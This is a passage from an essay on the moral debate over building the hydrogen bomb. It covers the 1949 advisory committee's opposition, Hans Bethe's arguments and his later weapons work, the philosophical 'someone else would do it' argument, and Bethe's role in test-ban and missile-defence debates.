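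One defence of Fermi and Rabi is that they called it wrong to *initiate* the programme, and a person can consistently think it wrong to start an arms race but permissible to stay in one. But Galison and Bernstein object that the two men, who thought atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, never explained why the United States would need a Super if the Soviets had one. Fermi put his position more modestly at Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954, where he recalled thinking that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

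The majority's "never" was also less firm than it looks. The six wrote in their next sentence that mankind would be better off without a demonstration that the weapon worked "until the present climate of world opinion changes". According to the hearing extracts in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer testified that the committee had told the commission its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". The commission's lawyer then read him the sentence containing "never", and he conceded that he had signed it. Nine days before signing, he had written to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon".

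The members wrote the statements in a hurry, and they agreed more about what to recommend than about why. An interviewer later reported Oppenheimer's view that they had reached "a meeting of sensibilities", which seems about right. Neither statement should therefore be treated as a worked-out moral theory.

### The case for building it

The five commissioners split three to two against the bomb. They explained their disagreement to Truman in November in *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (Lilienthal, 1949). Gordon Dean, who was in the minority with Lewis Strauss, thought that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly, might shake Western Europe's confidence, and would have "no good effect on the Kremlin". The two men proposed approaching Moscow through secret channels about controlling weapons of mass destruction,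 and building the Super if that failed and the military agreed. In practice, this was fairly close to what Fermi and Rabi wanted, though Dean and Strauss, unlike them, did not think the bomb evil.

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, attacked the moral argument against the hydrogen bomb. He wrote to Truman, in a letter quoted by Galison and Bernstein, that he could see "no moral dividing line" between one big explosion and many smaller ones that did as much damage. He asked what distinguished a thousand square miles scorched by one Super from the same area destroyed by 143 fission bombs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in January that war itself was immoral and that the blame belonged to whoever started it. They denied wanting to destroy large cities as an end in itself.

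McMahon was right that the number of bombs cannot matter by itself, because a town destroyed in stages is no better off than one destroyed all at once. But a government that plans to drop 143 bombs can stop after ten and has to keep deciding to continue, while a government that uses a Super decides only once. Someone who agrees with McMahon that the two attacks are equally bad might also conclude that both are wrong.

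Lee DuBridge, a physicist who had signed the majority statement, gave a different answer in December. He argued that a great step towards weapons of terror would worsen the country's moral position, whatever it already was, though he did not claim that an atomic bomb was moral and a Super immoral. If that position was bad, he asked, why not improve it? He also doubted the Super's military value. A Super with a thousand times the energy of an atomic bomb would destroy about a hundred times the area, but thirty atomic bombs could probably do as well against any real target. Each Super would also use material and reactor time that could otherwise produce about eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge reckoned that a Super would be only two or three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed.

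The bomb's supporters had a stronger argument about the Soviet Union. Karl Compton, a physicist who advised the Defense Department and was the brother of the Met Lab's Arthur Compton, thought it foolish to forgo the bomb without inspection. After talking to Oppenheimer, Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. In late January Harold Urey, the chemist who had discovered deuterium, warned publicly that if only the Soviets had the bomb, they would probably deliver an ultimatum to surrender.

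These were serious fears. Stalin's government had tested an atomic bomb years earlier than many American officials expected, and an American promise could not bind it. A president who renounced the weapon would be risking other people's lives as well as his own reputation. Strauss even considered it a duty to the nation to arm as fully as possible. The opponents could not answer him just by saying that the bomb was terrible, because he thought facing it without one would be worse.

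### Bethe's estimate of the damage

Bethe gave the GAC technical evidence during its October meeting. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, he recalls that he also volunteered his opinion that "one should not do it", for more or less Conant's reasons. As Bethe understood them, Conant thought atomic bombs were bad enough and did not want any responsibility for making them more powerful. After Truman's announcement, Bethe argued his case publicly in an article in the April 1950 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

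Bethe (1950), in *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb*, began with the physics. He ruled out the fear that the bomb could set fire to the atmosphere or the ocean, because a mass as small as the earth would lose heat far too quickly to keep the reaction going. Then he assumed a bomb with a thousand times the energy of the one dropped on Hiroshima and worked out how far its effects would reach:

| Effect | How the radius grows | Radius at Hiroshima | Radius with 1,000 times the energy |
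|---|---|---|---|
| Severe destruction by blast | As the cube root of the energy, so 10 times | 1 mile | 10 miles |
| Fatal burns from the flash | As the square root of the energy, so about 30 times | 4,000 to 5,000 feet | 20 miles or more |

The blast radius grows as the cube root of the energy because the energy spreads through a volume, and a sphere ten times as wide has a thousand times the volume. Heat from the flash spreads over the surface of a sphere, which grows only as the square of the radius, so burns reach further. The hydrogen bomb would flatten about a hundred times as much ground as the Hiroshima bomb and could burn people to death over an area several hundred times as large. Bethe knew that readers skim figures like these, so he asked them to picture Chicago, with all its suburbs and most of their inhabitants, wiped out in a single flash.

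The United States exploded a bomb of about this size at Bikini in March 1954. Bethe had worried too little about radioactivity. He had expected dangerous material to spread over a large area mainly if someone designed the bomb's case to produce it. Garwin and von Hippel (2005) report in *In Memoriam* that fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and led to one man's death.

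### Means and ends

Bethe called the moral question the most important one. His opponents said that any weapon was justified if it kept a brutal dictatorship from dominating the world, and that it was better to lose one's life than one's liberty. Bethe agreed with the second point but denied that the choice was between life and liberty.

Bethe's main argument was that "our conflict with Russia is mainly about means". Americans had little quarrel with the Soviet government's professed aim of a decent standard of living for everybody. They objected to its methods, which included running labour camps, teaching people to spy on their friends, suppressing free speech and breaking treaties. If its methods made the Soviet system hateful, a country that fought it by slaughtering millions would give up its own reason for fighting. Bethe doubted that anyone could convince the Russians of the value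 of the individual by killing millions of them. He thought people would remember such a war, like Genghis Khan's, for how the victors had fought it.

A critic could reply that the Soviet leaders' aims were not so innocent, because they also wanted power. Bethe's argument still holds, because it depends only on the claim that methods were a large part of the objection. A stronger reply is that the Allies had burned German and Japanese cities, and few Americans thought this had destroyed the case against Nazism. Bethe never regarded the Second World War as a bad cause. To answer this, he would have to say either that bombing cities had been wrong too or that it had stopped short of a limit that hydrogen bombs would cross.

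He also predicted that even the winner of a hydrogen war would lose its liberties, because people struggling for food and shelter would have no strength left for democracy or decency. He pointed to Germany, where he thought many people had lost all sense of morality when the necessities of life ran out. The idea went back to October 1949, when he and the physicist Victor Weisskopf tried to imagine such a war and agreed that the world left after a victory would not be one they wanted to preserve. This may be the more persuasive half of his case, since it could persuade even a reader who cares only about Americans. But it concerns a war in which both sides use hydrogen bombs, so it gives no reason against having a few to prevent that war.

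Buckley had asked why, if atomic bombs were tolerable, the hydrogen bomb was not. Bethe thought there was a "deep feeling" in the country that using atomic bombs on Japan had been a mistake. He also thought the failure to abolish them was no reason to add something "a thousand times worse". The atomic bomb had been a thousand times as powerful as the largest ordinary bombs, and people had seen then that they needed a new approach. The hydrogen bomb was just as great a step, he argued, so they had as strong a reason to look for a new approach again. On Eleanor Roosevelt's television programme that February, he had said that an atomic bomb could still be used against military targets, but a hydrogen bomb could mean only the wholesale destruction of civilians.

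That is the best reason he gave, but it applies to very large bombs, not to fusion as such. A designer can make a hydrogen bomb small or a fission bomb large. Bethe remarked in 1982 that a pure fission bomb had reached about half a megaton, more than thirty times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The GAC had mentioned smaller Supers in 1949 but wrongly dismissed them as uneconomical, and hydrogen bombs of a few hundred kilotons or less later became ordinary weapons. So the second step of the argument, that nobody could use a hydrogen bomb without massacring civilians, was true of the bomb people were discussing in 1950 but not of every hydrogen bomb developed later.

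### The pledge and the exception

Bethe answered Urey's fear of an ultimatum on military grounds. He argued that the United States would not have to surrender, because the Soviets could not destroy all its bombs and planes at once, and its atomic bombs could "even the score". He also thought hydrogen bombs would leave the United States more exposed than the Soviet Union, because it had many more large cities, some of them near the coast, where submarines could reach them.

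He conceded that there was some case for building the bomb so that Americans could retaliate in kind, and so prevent the Russians from using theirs. He called this reason "the only one which has any validity at all".

If that was the reason for building the bomb, Bethe said, the country should announce it. Early in February he and eleven other physicists had issued a statement calling the bomb "a means of extermination of whole populations" and asking the United States to pledge not to use it unless someone had first used one against the country or its allies. Bethe thought that without this pledge, generals would be blamed in a war for not opening with a hydrogen attack. The pledge would mean they were blamed for opening with one instead. He wanted the United States to make it unilaterally because talks with Moscow were slow and frustrating. He admitted that the Soviets might not rely on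 it, but hoped that even some doubt would make them wait.

The exception considerably weakens the prohibition. A deterrent works only if the enemy believes that it will be used, so the country must build the bombs, test them and train crews to deliver them, which are nearly the same preparations that Strauss wanted. If the threat fails, carrying it out means killing millions of Russians who had no say in the attack, which Bethe had called mass slaughter. Earlier in the article, he had also written that anyone who wished to use the bomb against Russia "either as a threat or in actual warfare" was committing the fallacy that the end justifies the means.

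He could escape the contradiction by distinguishing a threat meant to extract concessions from one meant only to prevent an attack. That difference is real, and the pledge was meant to mark it. But he would still be making a threat that he could not rightly carry out. Perhaps he could have accepted a bluff, but a bluff that thousands of officers have to keep up is hard to distinguish from a real intention to use the weapon.

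The exception is also hard to reconcile with his own military judgement. If atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, hydrogen bombs would add little to deterrence, and he had no need to allow them. He seems to have been unsure. In February he had told the director of Los Alamos that it was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security" to develop the weapon. By April he was in effect arguing that it was wrong to use it first but not necessarily wrong to build it. This change removed one obstacle to his later work on the bomb, although he gave other reasons for doing that work.

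Even so, a government that meant the pledge would need fewer bombs, would not plan a surprise attack, and would have less reason to hurry. Truman made no such pledge. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), he promised only to continue the work "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved".

### Whether the Soviet Union would have agreed

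Bethe wrote in 1954 that he still thought the government should have explored an agreement with the Soviet Union before going ahead with the bomb. The best-known evidence against him comes from Andrei Sakharov, the physicist whose ideas led to the first Soviet hydrogen bombs. Sakharov remained convinced that his work had been necessary. According to EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he believed that Soviet leaders would have seen any American renunciation, temporary or permanent, as "a clever feint" or as "the manifestation of stupidity". Either way, they would have avoided the trap and taken advantage at once. Garwin and Gottfried, who admired Bethe, conclude from Sakharov's memoirs that the Soviet authorities would never have considered the agreement that Fermi and Rabi proposed.

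Sakharov's opinion counts heavily against Oppenheimer's apparent belief that the Soviets would build the bomb if the United States did, but not otherwise. The physicist Luis Alvarez remembered Oppenheimer saying this over lunch during the October meeting. Sakharov worked in the Soviet programme from 1948 and knew the people who ran it, so his opinion deserves more weight than an American's guess. But it is still only an opinion, because Stalin never received an offer of American restraint.

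It also weakens Fermi and Rabi's position less than the majority's. If Moscow had refused or ignored the pledge they proposed, the United States could have reconsidered after losing a few months. Henry Smyth, the physicist among the commissioners, told Truman that a decision not to go ahead would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed.

How risky a delay would have been depends on how close the Soviets were. People often defended Truman's decision by pointing out that a Soviet test followed the first American one by barely ten months, in August 1953. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the *Bulletin*, used Sakharov's account to reject this comparison. The Soviet device of 1953 was a large boosted fission bomb, and three years passed between the American test and the first Soviet test of a corresponding design. Herbert York, who had directed a weapons laboratory, also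 came to think that the GAC's advice had been basically right. But the United States had worked hard to get that three-year lead. If it had done no work on the bomb from 1950, the Soviets might have finished first, and the argument would then depend on whether atomic bombs were enough to deter them.

If the bomb was wrong in itself, a Soviet refusal would not make it right to build. Hardly any of the scientists said whether they would renounce the Super even if it meant defeat. Fermi, Rabi and the majority did not have to, because they all added that atomic bombs would protect the country. Bethe came closest when he imagined a world under Soviet rule, in which people could resist the occupation only "spiritually", and asked how they would find the moral strength if they already treated morality as secondary. But he was imagining a country that had lost a war fought with hydrogen bombs, not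 one that had lost because it refused to build them.

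## The argument that someone else would build it

Bethe published his case against the hydrogen bomb in April 1950. That summer he began calculations for the bomb, and in 1952 he spent months at Los Alamos helping to design the first one. One reason he later gave was that if he had not worked on it, somebody else would have. People who do work they dislike often give this reason, and it is hard to answer because it is often at least partly true.

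### From opponent to designer

Bethe at first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. In *Hans Bethe*, a 1972 American Institute of Physics interview, he recalls that Lewis Strauss offered to make up any lost salary if he joined the project, and that he could not get Strauss to see that money had nothing to do with his refusal. According to The New York Review of Books, he told Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, in February 1950 that he would not even discuss the Super on his visits there. In *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, Bethe says he met "almost universal hostility" when he went to Los Alamos around 1 April and defended the General Advisory Committee's advice.

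Bethe went back that summer intending to work only on fission weapons. By then Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett had checked Teller's design by hand and found that it would need an enormous amount of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen. Bethe saw a chance to show that nobody could make a hydrogen bomb, and he began working on this at Cornell with a graduate student, George Bell. In Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, from April 1954, he called this hope "the main motive" for starting work on thermonuclear reactions. Proof that the bomb was impossible would have protected both countries, because the Soviet Union could not have built it either.

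The Korean War also began that June. Bethe told his interviewer in 1972 that he had seen it as direct aggression and feared a Soviet attack on Western Europe, and that this had made him much more willing to help with weapons of any kind.

Bethe seems to have sincerely hoped to prove the hydrogen bomb impossible, because in January 1951 he was still arguing against the project at Los Alamos. Herbert York found this hope "somewhat naive", according to the London Review of Books. His criticism was reasonable, because Ulam's calculations counted against only one design. To prove that nobody could ever make a hydrogen bomb, Bethe would have had to rule out designs that nobody had thought of yet.

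Teller and Ulam thought of a new design for the hydrogen bomb in the spring of 1951. Galison and Bernstein explain that earlier designs had used a fission bomb to make the hydrogen fuel extremely hot, whereas the new one used the fission bomb's radiation to compress it. Bethe was convinced almost at once that this would work. He concluded that the Soviets might well find the same design on their own, and that the United States therefore had to build the bomb, and quickly.

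That June Bethe helped explain the design to the government's advisers at Princeton. In May 1982 he told Martin Sherwin, in the interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that he had given the main presentation because Teller thought he would be more persuasive. But in remarks he published that autumn, he wrote that Teller had given it and that he had spoken afterward. Because these accounts from the same year conflict, his later accounts of his motives also need some caution.

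From February 1952 until July or August, Bethe worked at Los Alamos on the calculations and design for the hydrogen bomb. Garwin and Gottfried say that he headed the laboratory's theoretical megaton group. He recalled in 1972 that even then he was pleased whenever something suggested the bomb might fail, but it worked when it was tested on 1 November.

### What he said about it afterwards

Writers often run Bethe's later judgements together, although he made them over several decades:

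| Date | Where | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | His own history of the bomb, published in 1982 | The bomb was "a calamity", but once in a race, "one clearly must endeavor to win it". |
| 10 March 1968 | A profile by L. Edson in *The New York Times Magazine* | "If I didn't work on the bomb somebody else would." This had seemed logical, but "sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist". |
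| Date uncertain | Quoted in the London Review of Books in 2000 | "I still have the feeling I have done the wrong thing." |
| 1983 | "The Ethical Responsibilities of Scientists", in *Center Magazine* | The bomb was "unnecessary" and "should not have been done". |

The "calamity" passage comes from the article Bethe wrote in 1954 to rebut a book that blamed Los Alamos and Oppenheimer for delaying the bomb. The article was secret until about 1980, according to a reprint by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) distinguishes it from a more technical history that Bethe wrote for senior officials in 1952.

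In his encyclopedia article *Bethe, Hans*, Adam Briggle traces the remark that somebody else would build the weapon to page 125 of Edson's profile. The London Review of Books prints the admission of wrongdoing right after that remark, joined by an ellipsis, and presents both as something Bethe wrote. Since the remark appeared in a magazine profile, he more likely said it to a reporter. The admission may come from the same conversation, but the ellipsis could also join remarks made years apart.

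Bethe said only that he had the feeling he had done wrong, which may be closer to agent-regret (the regret people can feel at having caused harm even without fault) than to a confession. His remark that somebody else would build the bomb if he didn't dates from 1968, so it is weaker evidence of what moved him in 1951 than the reasons he gave in 1954, when events were fresh. Those were his hope of proving the bomb impossible and then the race with the Soviets.

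### The argument and its two "somebodies"

Anyone who uses the replaceability argument to defend work on a weapon is committed to something like this:

1. If I refuse, someone else will do the work about as well and about as soon.
2. So the weapon will come at about the same time whether or not I take part.
3. It is wrong to take part only if doing so makes things worse than they would otherwise have been.
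4. So it is not wrong for me to take part.

The argument concludes that taking part is permissible, so it is a justification rather than an excuse. Whether someone else would have built the weapon is a factual question, and the answer differs from case to case. The argument also assumes that taking part is permissible if it doesn't make things worse, a moral principle that many philosophers reject.

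In Bethe's case, "someone else" could mean another American who would replace him at Los Alamos, or a Soviet physicist who would build a bomb for Stalin. He could not consistently use both possibilities to defend his choice. If another American could do the work just as well, the United States would have had its bomb on time without him, so fear of the Soviets gave him no reason to go. But if the country needed him to keep ahead, he was not replaceable and could not say that his going made no difference.

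He could reply that if the project did not need him, he did no harm by joining, and if it did, he was right to join. But that defence works only if it was good for the United States to have the bomb sooner.

### How likely a Soviet bomb was

Bethe told Sherwin in 1982 that once the new design existed, the Soviets could presumably find it too, because anyone who had the idea was almost sure to succeed. But he also thought the idea had taken extraordinary luck. At the 1954 hearing he called it "a stroke of genius", and in his article that year he compared it with the discovery of fission and wrote that it would be folly to count on such miracles. In *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, Bethe (1952) had already rejected the view that the Soviets could have reached a usable weapon by straightforward development from what the spy Klaus Fuchs gave them in 1946.

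These views are compatible, since an idea can be hard to think of but easy to use. But they make it less certain that the Soviets would soon have had the bomb anyway. Bethe seems to have known this, since he recalled telling a congressional committee in about 1954 that the Soviets might get the idea the next day or in twenty years.

Bethe also repeated to Sherwin a theory he had heard from a British weapons scientist, that the Soviets worked out the design from radioactive debris of the American test in 1952. If so, the Americans built their bomb to avoid falling behind and made a Soviet one more likely by doing so. Bethe found the theory plausible but did not know whether it was true. Sakharov's memoirs are evidence against it, because he says a chemist poured the Soviet team's sample of debris down the drain before anyone could analyse it.

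A cautious person might still have gone ahead in 1951, because the Soviets had good physicists and being wrong about them could have been very dangerous. Bethe, however, did not think such a mistake would have been ruinous. In 1954 he considered what he called the worst case, in which the Soviets had a hydrogen bomb and the United States had only fission weapons. Using published figures of one megaton for the Soviet bomb and a thousand American bombs of half a megaton each, he concluded that forgoing the hydrogen bomb would have been "by no means fatal". He granted that this was partly hindsight, but his conclusion makes it unclear why he thought the United States clearly had to win the race.

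He also blamed the United States for starting the race. Once it announced it would go ahead, he wrote, "the Russians clearly had no choice but to do the same". He was probably too hard on his own side, since Sakharov was already working on a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

### Whether another American could have replaced him

Bethe had seen others take over work that a leading physicist declined. In 1944 he wanted Teller to take charge of the detailed calculations for the implosion bomb, but Teller, who preferred to work on the Super, declined. Partly because Bethe's division was short of people, Los Alamos brought in members of the British team under Rudolf Peierls. They did the calculations, and the plutonium bomb was ready the next summer.

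One of the British scientists was Fuchs, the spy. Nobody could have expected Teller to foresee this, and he had not refused on principle. But the episode shows that a large project can replace even a brilliant man, and that his replacement may change the outcome in ways that have nothing to do with skill.

By 1951 theorists were harder to find. John Wheeler, a physicist setting up a hydrogen bomb group at Princeton, wrote to Richard Feynman that March that the shortage of people to assess ideas and make early designs was "to me terrifying". He told Feynman that he could make a bigger difference in the group than anywhere else in the country. Feynman declined. Two weeks later Wheeler complained to Ernest Lawrence about how few theorists were doing the work. Wheeler was recruiting and may have exaggerated, and Bethe reports that the theoretical division at Los Alamos grew from 22 scientists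 to 35 during 1950. But few of the new people can have had Bethe's experience.

Replacing Bethe might have kept the hydrogen bomb on schedule but delayed the work his replacement would otherwise have done. In September 1950 the General Advisory Committee regretted that the hydrogen bomb was already taking effort at Los Alamos away from fission weapons.

Ulam thought it a great "conceit" to assume that if you refuse to work on something, nobody else can do it. His warning is fair, but a scientist can refuse without assuming this, because a refusal may delay a weapon even if it can't prevent one.

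An invented example shows how. Suppose that when a certain physicist refuses, the laboratory has an 80% chance of finding a replacement, who takes a month to catch up. If it finds nobody, the weapon is six months late. The average delay is:

0.8 × 1 month + 0.2 × 6 months = 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 months

The actual delay would be either one month or six, but the physicist has to decide without knowing which. The two-month average takes both possibilities into account, and more than half of it comes from the less likely one, the six-month delay. So even someone who will probably be replaced cannot honestly say that refusing makes no difference. If several colleagues also refuse, replacements become harder to find. If the chance of finding one falls to 50%, the average delay rises to three and a half months.

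This arithmetic doesn't show whether delay is good. Someone who wants time for negotiations will welcome two months, while someone who fears the Soviets are ahead will consider them dangerous. The arithmetic also leaves open whether a person may take part in wrongful work when refusing would cause no delay.

### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams invented a case about that last question for "A Critique of Utilitarianism", his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished his doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The colleague says that if George refuses, the job will go to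 a man with no such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

If only results matter, George should accept the job, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams thought this reasoning leaves out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as distinct from what others do because we failed to stop them. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the commitments on which he has built his life. To expect him to drop it as soon as someone else's plans change which choice has better results is to attack his integrity, by which Williams meant the connection between a person's actions and his deepest convictions.

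Williams thought that consequences can sometimes outweigh integrity. In a companion case, a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and the soldiers' captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought that Jim probably should. So someone can accept everything Williams wrote about George and still think that a great enough danger would have justified what Bethe did.

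Bethe had less reason than George to take the job. He had a professorship, did not need the money, and was not keeping out a more zealous man. The laboratory had urged Teller to direct the theoretical work on the first full-scale test, but he turned it down and left Los Alamos in the autumn of 1951. Bethe arrived a few months later and, by his own account, worked to the best of his ability. He did not let his reluctance slow the work, which is one reason a reluctant weapons scientist might be useful.

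Bethe's convictions, however, were more divided than George's. He thought the bomb terrible, but he also felt bound to defend the country that had taken him in. He wished he were a more consistent idealist, which comes close to saying that he had acted against a conviction. Yet he doubted that keeping to it would have achieved much. Briggle quotes a 1983 exchange in which someone asked Bethe whether it is right to join immoral research just because others will do it anyway. Bethe answered, "No, but that is just to save my own soul," and added that his refusal would not save the world.

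With that "no", Bethe gave up the replaceability argument as a justification. He then treated refusal as if it could benefit only the person refusing. Jonathan Glover had a similar worry in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He discussed Alexander Solzhenitsyn's line that the lie may come into the world "but not through me", and doubted that anyone should follow it strictly. A person who cares more about clean hands than about what happens to other people seems to have the wrong priorities.

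But Glover thought that people who justify a choice by its results should count all of them, including its influence on others. Bethe's choice probably did influence others. In 1950 he recruited Bell to help show that the bomb would not work, and by 1972 Bell had spent his whole career at Los Alamos. Bell might have gone there anyway, but a student who sees his teacher drop a public objection has less reason to keep his own.

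### When being replaceable matters

The moral principle in the argument has an obvious counterexample. We hold a hired killer responsible for murder even if his client would otherwise have hired someone else to kill the same victim. The killer acted for his own reasons, like Jones in Frankfurt's example.

Yet replacements sometimes matter. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a hundred trapped miners threatened by floodwater. Four people can raise them by standing on a platform, and I could be one of the four. If I instead went elsewhere and saved ten other people by myself, a fifth person would take my place on the platform. I should leave, because a hundred and ten people would then live rather than a hundred. I would miss this if I credited myself with a quarter of the miners, since I would then think that I save twenty-five people by staying and only ten by leaving.

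If a good deed can matter less because someone else would have done it, a harmful one can presumably do less damage for the same reason. But an act can be wrong even when it makes no difference to the result, as when a killer's victim would have died anyway. So a weapons scientist can reasonably point out that someone else would have done the work, and that may count for something, but he still needs a reason for having done it himself.

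### One part in a large project

A person who cannot argue that they would have been replaced may argue instead that they did very little. More than a hundred thousand people worked on the Manhattan Project, and most of them could truthfully say that they contributed almost nothing to the bomb. This is a separate argument, because the size of a person's contribution does not determine how easily someone else could have made it.

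Glover tested the argument with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans, which clearly harms that person. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but now each bandit can claim that nobody would notice the loss of one bean. Glover thought this absurd and proposed dividing the harm, so that if a hundred beans make a meal, taking one from each of a hundred people is as bad as taking one person's lunch.

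Parfit used a similar case, in which a thousand torturers each increase the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. He drew a different and broader lesson from it, that even if an act harms nobody by itself, it may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He applied the same principle to two gunmen who fire at once, when either bullet alone would have killed.

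Parfit's principle is a reply to the worker who says his own share was too small to notice, but it is harder to apply when replacements are waiting. Parfit defined the group that caused a harm as the smallest set of people who could have prevented it by all acting differently. If enough willing strangers are ready to take over, the workers alone could not have prevented the harm, so the group would have to include strangers who did nothing. This difficulty is probably not serious for the hydrogen bomb. Wheeler could not fill his posts, so the project would have struggled if most of the theorists who took part had refused. Bethe himself suggested to Sherwin that France might have been so slow to get the bomb because few of its best scientists wanted to work on weapons.

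According to Briggle, Bethe thought that during the Cold War the American scientific community should not refuse weapons work as a group, because it would then be setting itself above elected government. That is a reasonable fear about a strike meant to force the government to change its policy. But many scientists can refuse separately, each for reasons of conscience, without claiming to govern anybody. If one scientist's refusal is useless because someone else will do the work, and a refusal by all of them is illegitimate, then scientists can never legitimately make a difference by refusing, which is hard to believe.

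Christopher Kutz takes another approach in *Complicity* (2000), using the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945 as a main example. So many aircraft took part that no single crew's bombs made much difference to the firestorm. Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally do their part in a common project and know what the project is, whatever difference they make. He therefore does not try to calculate each airman's share.

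Kutz's view distinguishes people by what they intended rather than by what their work caused. A machinist in Tennessee who didn't know what the factory was for did not intend to help build a bomb, even if his work was vital, whereas a junior theorist at Los Alamos did, even if his calculations turned out to be useless. The view also distinguishes Bethe in 1950, when he was trying to show that a hydrogen bomb was impossible, from Bethe in 1952, when he was trying to make one work, though his calculations may have looked much the same in both years.

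One objection to Kutz's view is that it makes people accountable too easily. It seems harsh to hold a clerk who typed reports accountable for Hiroshima in the same way as the director. Kutz can reply that people can be accountable without being equally to blame, and that what others may fairly demand of a person depends on his position in the group. His view also applies only if the group did something wrong, so it cannot settle the dispute between Bethe and anyone who thought the hydrogen bomb was necessary.

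### Whether Bethe could use either plea

Bethe played a large part in making the atomic bomb. He ran a division of more than thirty scientists and worked on critical problems himself. Garwin and Gottfried report that late in life he was still proud of having designed a neutron initiator, the device that starts the chain reaction at the right moment, and that Niels Bohr had judged his design better than Fermi's.

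Bethe might have made a slightly stronger case by claiming that he was replaceable. John von Neumann solved a problem about the shaped explosives around the plutonium that had defeated Bethe, so the project did not depend on Bethe for everything. But when Bethe described Teller's refusal, he complained that his division "could ill afford to dispense with the services of any of its members", which, if true, surely applied to him as its leader.

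The claim that someone else would have done the work is more believable for 1952, when Bethe no longer headed the division. The design existed, the laboratory was large, and he said in 1972 that the work was in good hands. The United States would have had a hydrogen bomb without him, but it is much less certain that it would have had one by 1 November 1952. Bethe wrote that the design ran into major difficulties early that year, while he was there, and that the technical preparations were in a crisis. He generously credited the whole group with solving the difficulties. That may have been accurate, but losing him during a crisis would still have hurt the group.

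By his own standards, a delay of a few months would have mattered. That autumn he wrote privately to Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, to support postponing the test so that the next president could take part in the decision and perhaps try again for an agreement with the Soviets. If he thought a delay might do that much good, he could hardly maintain that it made no difference whether he had helped to meet the date.

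Bethe later put more trust in individual refusal. In his 1995 appeal he wrote that "individual scientists can still influence this process by withholding their skills". This does not quite contradict what he had said in 1983, because the Cold War had since ended and a scientist who refused was less likely to leave his country at a disadvantage. But individual scientists were, if anything, easier to replace in 1995 than in 1952, so if refusing could still make a difference in 1995, Bethe's own refusal could have made one in 1952.

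## Staying to influence policy or refusing to take part

Bethe also went back to Los Alamos in the early 1950s because he thought that if he stayed around the laboratory he "might still be a force for disarmament", as Garwin and von Hippel quote him. Someone who reasons this way assumes that the weapon will exist and thinks he can do more good near the people who control it than at a distance. Bethe's reason can be roughly checked against his record, since he went on advising the government, or arguing with it, for more than forty years. Other scientists refused to take part in weapons work.

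### Bethe and the test ban

Bethe's presence at Los Alamos did nothing for disarmament at first. The hydrogen bomb test that he privately wanted to postpone in 1952 went ahead on schedule. His chance came in 1957, when President Eisenhower, shaken by the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, created the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Bethe was one of its first members, and at his suggestion the government set up a panel, which he chaired, to study whether a ban on nuclear tests could be verified and whether it would benefit the United States.

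The panel produced the first design for a verification system. In 1958 American, British and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed on a network of 180 seismic stations, which they thought could detect underground explosions above five kilotons. Opponents of a ban had objected to Bethe, so he attended only as an adviser to the American delegation.

Teller and his colleagues then thought of a way the Soviets could cheat. Setting off a bomb inside a huge underground cavity would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 70, so a 300-kiloton explosion would look like one of about four kilotons, just too small for the network to detect. The cavity would have to be about a thousand feet across, and digging it in secret would be an enormous task. Garwin and Gottfried recall that Bethe was sceptical until he did his own analysis, and then agreed that the trick would work in principle. Admitting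 this was honest, but it hurt his cause. The United States demanded more inspections on Soviet soil than Moscow would accept, and the treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

The treaty stopped American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, and with them most of the fallout. But Garwin and Gottfried, Bethe's friends and allies, concede that it did little to slow the arms race, because testing moved underground. Bethe had been willing to accept a small risk of Soviet cheating. In 1960, during the dispute over detection, he wrote that "insistence on 100 percent security actually impairs our security".

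Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, gives Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, a key role in getting the partial test ban treaty ratified, and notes that the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, sympathised with arms control. Bethe got the government to consider a test ban seriously, but even a partial treaty required a president who wanted a ban.

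### Missile defence, from inside and outside

In 1967 President Johnson ordered a system of nuclear-armed rockets to shoot down incoming missiles. Bethe had studied such systems for years on a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) and had already decided to oppose the order in public. He and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who also advised the government, published an article in *Scientific American* in March 1968, after officials checked it for secrets. They explained that an attacker could overwhelm the defence cheaply with decoys and disguised warheads.

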